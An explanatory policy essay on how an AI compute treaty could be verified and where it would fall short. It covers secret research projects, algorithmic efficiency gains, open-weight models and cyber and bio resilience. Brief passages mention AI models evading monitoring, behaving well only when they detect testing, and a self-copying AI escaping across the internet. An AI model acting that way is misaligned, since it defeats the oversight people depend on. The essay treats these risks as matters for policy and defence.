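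Informants may be the quickest source, since people working on a secret project know about it from the first day. In May the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Changes in where researchers live and how much they publish can also point to a hidden project. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to warn him about an American bomb. A group of well-known AI researchers who stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town would attract similar attention.

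### Checking a ban on research

In June 2026 Scher listed 28 mechanisms that might help governments verify compliance with research limits like those in the draft treaty. Some still need a lot of development. Five, including teaching researchers the rules, would make violations less likely but wouldn't reveal any.

| Target | Number | Examples | A precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
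| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for informants, intelligence, search warrants, sting operations | The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects | Someone has to notice the project |
| Declared AI companies | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, review before publication | Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978 | Proving that inspectors see all the code |
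| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, scanning what people ask models to do | Cloud companies that look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining | No use against hidden chips |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for model weights and research secrets | Export controls on hacking software | A good idea may be only a few lines long |

How well these methods work depends on how many chips a researcher needs. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s cost about $240,000, fit in one server and are half the draft treaty's limit for undeclared chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

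But AI developers say that many methods that work well in small experiments work less well in large ones, and some of the most important advances help much more at a large scale. A secret group would therefore have to test its ideas on many more chips to learn which ones would improve a frontier model, and that would make the group easier to find.

Scher's most useful suggestion takes advantage of this by having inspectors examine the code of large declared training runs for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A group that made discoveries in secret would risk exposure whenever it used them on a big monitored cluster, but it could still use them freely on its own hidden chips. If it found a way to train a model with a tenth of the computing, its 48 chips would do the work of 480. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a shortage of chips would slow such a group,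 so it's hard to say how dangerous this would be.

### Automated researchers

Until recently, a secret project needed skilled people as well as chips. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow the most important ones. If AI systems did the research, a project might need only a few people to run the machines. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, as assumed earlier, a team of five would have only about a 5% chance of producing an informant.

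Forty-eight chips could replace a large staff. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier examples, and each AI agent used 50, the cluster could run about 1,900 agents day and night. The agents would be short of chips for their experiments, because they would be running on the same hardware. They might also have many bad ideas, but unlike human staff they wouldn't resign or talk to a journalist.

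Automation would make declared companies easier to supervise. AI agents leave a written record of their work, and another program can read all of it. Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems closely than to monitoring people this way.

A more ambitious option is to prevent AI models from becoming good at research. Scher mentions a possible rule limiting code to 5% of models' training data and capping their scores on tests of AI research. This would also make models worse at writing ordinary software, one of the main things customers pay for. It would come late, too, because capable models already exist and people have downloaded some of them. Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem in checking a research ban, and that they become a bigger problem once AI can do the research.

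### The cost to privacy and scientific freedom

Some of the 28 mechanisms would be familiar from a bank or a weapons laboratory, such as software that records what employees do on their work computers, or rooms where phones are banned. Others would affect people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. To check that nobody was using a model for forbidden research, a company would have to scan its customers' conversations. Many companies already scan for other kinds of misuse, but they don't have to prove to a foreign inspector that they have scanned every conversation.

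False accusations would be common if inspectors relied on weak tests. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and a lie detector catches 80% of the guilty but flags 10% of the innocent. It would flag 8 guilty people and 999 innocent ones. Scher includes lie detectors among the 28 mechanisms but concedes that scientists haven't shown them to be reliable, and would use a result only as a reason to investigate further. But an investigation can itself ruin a career, and in some countries the person investigated could face much worse.

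The harm to science would be less visible. Computer scientists often share code as they write it, but under Scher's scheme those in sensitive fields would need approval before publishing and perhaps before starting. An official would have to guess where the research might lead, which is difficult even for experts. A cautious official would probably refuse some work that could have improved medical software or made AI safer.

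Scher accepts that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and considers whistleblower schemes among the safest options. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards would work better in searches for large sites than for small ones. Inspectors looking for sites of 10,000 chips could concentrate on perhaps a thousand large buildings, most of which belong to companies. To find every group of 100 chips, they would have to choose among millions of ordinary businesses, and a democracy would need very strong evidence of danger before allowing that.

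## Why a treaty that is kept could still leave the danger

If governments signed a treaty limiting training compute and all of them obeyed it, some of the danger would remain. Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| How hard to reverse | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; a new method needs far less training; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; a model that can survive without people gets loose |
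| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new ones; developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; more countries reach the frontier, or the United States and China go to war |
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political power; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations |

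Governments that kept a treaty would deal with most of the bottom row by admitting inspectors, leaving the monitors alone and punishing violations. They would have less control over the top row. A low cap could prevent a dangerous model if it took effect early enough, but nobody can withdraw a better algorithm once people know it. Barnett also counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could help build a more dangerous successor, or if somebody could modify it to do so. It could therefore be too late for a treaty well before any model could cause a disaster by itself.

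### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will need C/g^t operations after t years. Barnett cites estimates of g that range from 3 to 60. One of the more recent, about sixfold a year, comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind put the scores from many different tests on a single scale. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need

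10^26 / 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

in two years. The table gives the results for all three rates. It also shows when the capability would fit under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24, and when the owner of 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep undeclared, could train it within a year.

| Efficiency gain each year | Operations needed after two years | Fits under a cap of 10^24 after | Within reach of 16 H100s after |
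|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years | 3.0 years |
| Sixtyfold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

The last two columns show that within months of a capability becoming legal to train, it could also be trained where no inspector would look.

These rates may be too high for a world with a treaty. Estimates based on test scores can exaggerate progress, because later developers train their models with the tests in mind. Past gains also came from an industry that was free to run very large experiments. Even so, Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research for restraint to last more than a few months.

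Without such limits, they could lower the cap every year. To keep up with sixfold annual gains, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^22 after two years. It would ban the customer service model that the imaginary company near Cardiff wanted to train, which needs 5 × 10^22.

On 4 December, Anthropic published evidence that this problem already exists. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. The figure matters because California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than that many operations.

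Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

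David Sacks objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of what the leading frontier models use, and that the cost of complying would hurt small developers and help rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His worry is reasonable for a rule that requires paperwork, and much more serious for a cap that bans training outright. But if many of Anthropic's best models used less than 10^26 FLOPs, a regulator looking only at models near 10^27 would miss most of what the company sells.

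*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. A reply on the same page points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, not all, so the largest ones may have used more. If so, a cap of 10^26 operations would still restrain the most capable models today. But with sixfold gains a year, a model as capable as one that took 5 × 10^26 operations this year would fit under that cap in less than eleven months, as would every later model with the same ability.

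### Limits on the wrong quantity

Countries can also keep a treaty and still compete in whatever it leaves out. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. They did not limit warheads, so both put several on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing.

An AI treaty could go wrong in a similar way. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would agree on a series of limits, and none would cross the next one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a cap on compute, this would account for better algorithms, because a more efficient developer would reach the limit sooner. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz,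 2026) calls pretraining loss a good candidate for one such measure and quotes a METR employee who thought it "directionally much better than just compute".

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital cautions that the scores come from different test configurations, so the small differences may mean little.

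Moonshot AI's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a clearer case. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the older Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, while an unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. A limit on pretraining would have missed the whole increase, and Kaplan warns that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety risks of its own.

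Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring and how much of the company's research AI does. These measures track the dangers people fear more closely, but much of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

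Another option is to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel what they do. A company might train a stronger model and call it a safety experiment. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does toward the limit. They prefer a narrower rule, so that companies could use their remaining chips for safety, but they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

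### Models that people already have

A cap on new training does not restrict existing models, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold such a model, and 16 would leave some memory free for running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is bigger, with nearly 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, its weights would need 19 H100s, just above the draft treaty's limit for undeclared hardware, though engineers can often compress a model further with some loss of quality.

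A government that found a dangerous model could order the company to delete it, but it could not prove to a rival that no copy had survived. Training puts copies on many chips, and developers save intermediate versions. Barnett adds that someone might recover the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, and that the developer could do this much more easily than a thief. Suppose there are 200 copies, and inspectors are 99.9% sure they have destroyed each one. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. The developer would therefore need monitoring from then on, and even that would fail if someone had taken a copy earlier.

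Publication is even harder to undo, and it usually follows soon after the frontier moves. The 93-day gap that Raschka measured had been only 64 days a month earlier, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and several leading open models had started roughly two to six months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. If negotiators took a year to finish a treaty, most of the abilities that worried them at the start would probably be free to download by the end.

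Moonshot has tried a partial remedy. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training of the version it released, which then solved 81% of the hacking tasks instead of 90.5%. This roughly doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker could instead use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

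Someone could also train K3.1 Pro again on the missing material. In about ten weeks, 16 undeclared H100s could do all the retraining that the draft treaty allows. Still, Moonshot left the material out voluntarily, and the model apparently lost little ability as a result, since it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. If DeepSeek and the American open-weight developers did the same, attackers would have no better free model to switch to. This would be much easier to negotiate than a halt.

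### Criminals and countries outside the treaty

Criminals would not be parties to a treaty, and many of them need only the models that exist today. According to Burnham, Britain had more than six times as many AI-assisted attacks in November as its monthly average over the previous six months. Part of the increase may be due to investigators getting better at recognising when AI is involved. But a cap on future training would have prevented few, if any, of these attacks.

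A treaty applies to criminals only through the laws of its members. In March 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier, but the convention was not yet in force, and Japan passed a specific law against making sarin only after the attack. An AI treaty would also depend on each member to forbid dangerous uses, investigate them and prosecute offenders.

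The UN Security Council could impose rules on countries that stay out of an AI treaty. In 2004 it required every UN member to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, even if that member had not joined the treaties on those weapons. If the United States and China had already agreed on AI, neither would have much reason to veto a similar resolution. But many countries have been slow to carry out the 2004 resolution, and a gang can rent servers in whichever country enforces its laws least.

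### What an imperfect treaty would still do

A treaty could still be worth having. Suppose that training an AI system able to do research without people would take 10^26 operations today. By the table above, a cap of 10^24 would delay it by about two and a half years if efficiency improved sixfold annually, even without any limits on research. That is more than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If efficiency improved sixtyfold annually, the delay would be only 13 months. In either case, the cap would do nothing about a model trained before it took effect.

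A treaty could also reduce the risk of a disaster without eliminating it. If the risk is 2% a year, it is about 18% over ten years. A treaty that halved the yearly risk would cut the ten-year figure to about 10%. Few people would refuse a vaccine because it worked only half the time, and governments accept partial protection in most other areas of safety.

Violations would also become harder to pay for. Investors and customers now fund frontier models. A company that trained one illegally could not advertise it, sell it openly or recruit for it, so the money would have to come from a government or a very rich backer. That would not deter a state that wanted the model for its army, but it would remove the commercial reason for most companies to cheat.

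Barnett's main argument is that governments not ready to limit AI now could still keep the ability to do so later, at fairly small cost. They would find out who has AI chips, keep chipmaking machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspection, pay for research on monitoring, and make developers report capabilities and incidents. The United States and China could tell each other where their big data centres are. Small users would mostly rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large buildings.

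Renting computing capacity would also give more power to the handful of companies that already own most of it. Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, which is why the paper advises governments to act early. That uncertainty is a good reason to start a register of chips but a weaker reason for a halt, because people could say at any time that the point of no return might be near.

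### False confidence and an advantage for cheats

Some critics fear that a weak agreement would be worse than none, as the United States argued when it rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001. Ministers might spend less on defence if they and voters believed that a treaty had solved the problem. Risk depends on how many people attempt something dangerous and how often they succeed. If a treaty halved the number of attempts but complacency doubled the success rate, the risk would stay the same.

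A threshold can itself make officials complacent, because they may treat every model below it as safe. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if its developer used fewer operations than the threshold. A treaty could include a similar power and a published list of what it doesn't cover, though politicians would be reluctant to draw attention to that list. Governments have not been very vigilant without a treaty either, so the risk of complacency is a better argument for being open about a treaty's limits than for having no treaty.

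Cheating is a more serious worry, because a secret project that would have many close rivals in an open race could take the lead if everyone else stopped. But if it moved at a quarter of the industry's normal speed and inspectors took a year to find it, it would gain only about three months of ordinary progress. The countries that had kept to the treaty could catch up in about the same time if they still had their chips and teams.

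That calculation fails if the project speeds up during those months by automating its own research. It also fails if honest countries have dismantled what they would need to catch up. A halt lasting decades would have the same effect, because skilled people would find other jobs. Negotiators therefore face a conflict, because countries' ability to resume work quickly helps discourage cheating but makes rivals harder to reassure.

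### Work that governments need to do anyway

Much of the remaining danger depends on how well people can withstand an attack or an accident, and governments can improve that without agreement from the United States or China.

In cyber defence, the speed of repairs matters most. Suppose criminals take five days to exploit a newly published software flaw, and a hospital takes 30 days to fix it. The hospital is exposed for 25 days. If AI lets the criminals finish in one day, it is exposed for 29. But if the hospital also uses AI, and tests and installs the fix within three days, it is exposed for only two. For this hospital, faster repairs would achieve far more than denying the criminals a better model. Faster repairs would not help against unpublished flaws, so the hospital would also need offline backups and a way to treat patients while its computers are down.

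Governments can intervene at the physical steps of making a biological weapon. Someone with a good protocol for making a virus may still need to order genetic material, and the companies that make it can screen orders for known pathogens. Britain published voluntary guidance on this screening in 2024. AISI's experiment suggested that AI could raise a novice's chance of writing a feasible protocol from, say, 10% to 34%. If the chance of obtaining the material were 90%, the chance of getting both would rise from 9% to about 31%. Strict screening that cut the 90% to 30% would bring it back to about 10%. A determined group could look for a supplier that didn't screen orders, so screening would be a sensible subject for the G20.

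Screening will sometimes fail, so countries also need to detect outbreaks early and respond quickly. During its G7 presidency in 2021, Britain promoted a goal of having vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Meeting this goal would help whether an outbreak came from a laboratory, a market or a terrorist who had used an open-weight model.

Incident response has to be much faster. Barnett cites a RAND report on what governments could do about a dangerous AI system that was copying itself across the internet. The options included shutting down the internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, and Barnett doubts that even these would be enough. Governments would therefore need to act before the system spread. If the number of copies doubled every 12 hours, one copy would become 64 in three days and more than 16,000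 in a week. Cloud companies would need to know in advance who could ask them to suspend rented servers, and under what law, and to have practised doing so.

Finally, the time a treaty gains is of little use unless researchers learn to make AI safer during it. Under a rule like Westover and Sheffield's, companies that had used up their allowance for capabilities could use idle chips for this research. They would probably favour research that also improved their products, such as getting models to follow instructions more reliably. Governments could pay for research with less commercial appeal, including ways to prove that a company has deleted a model, or to tell whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.
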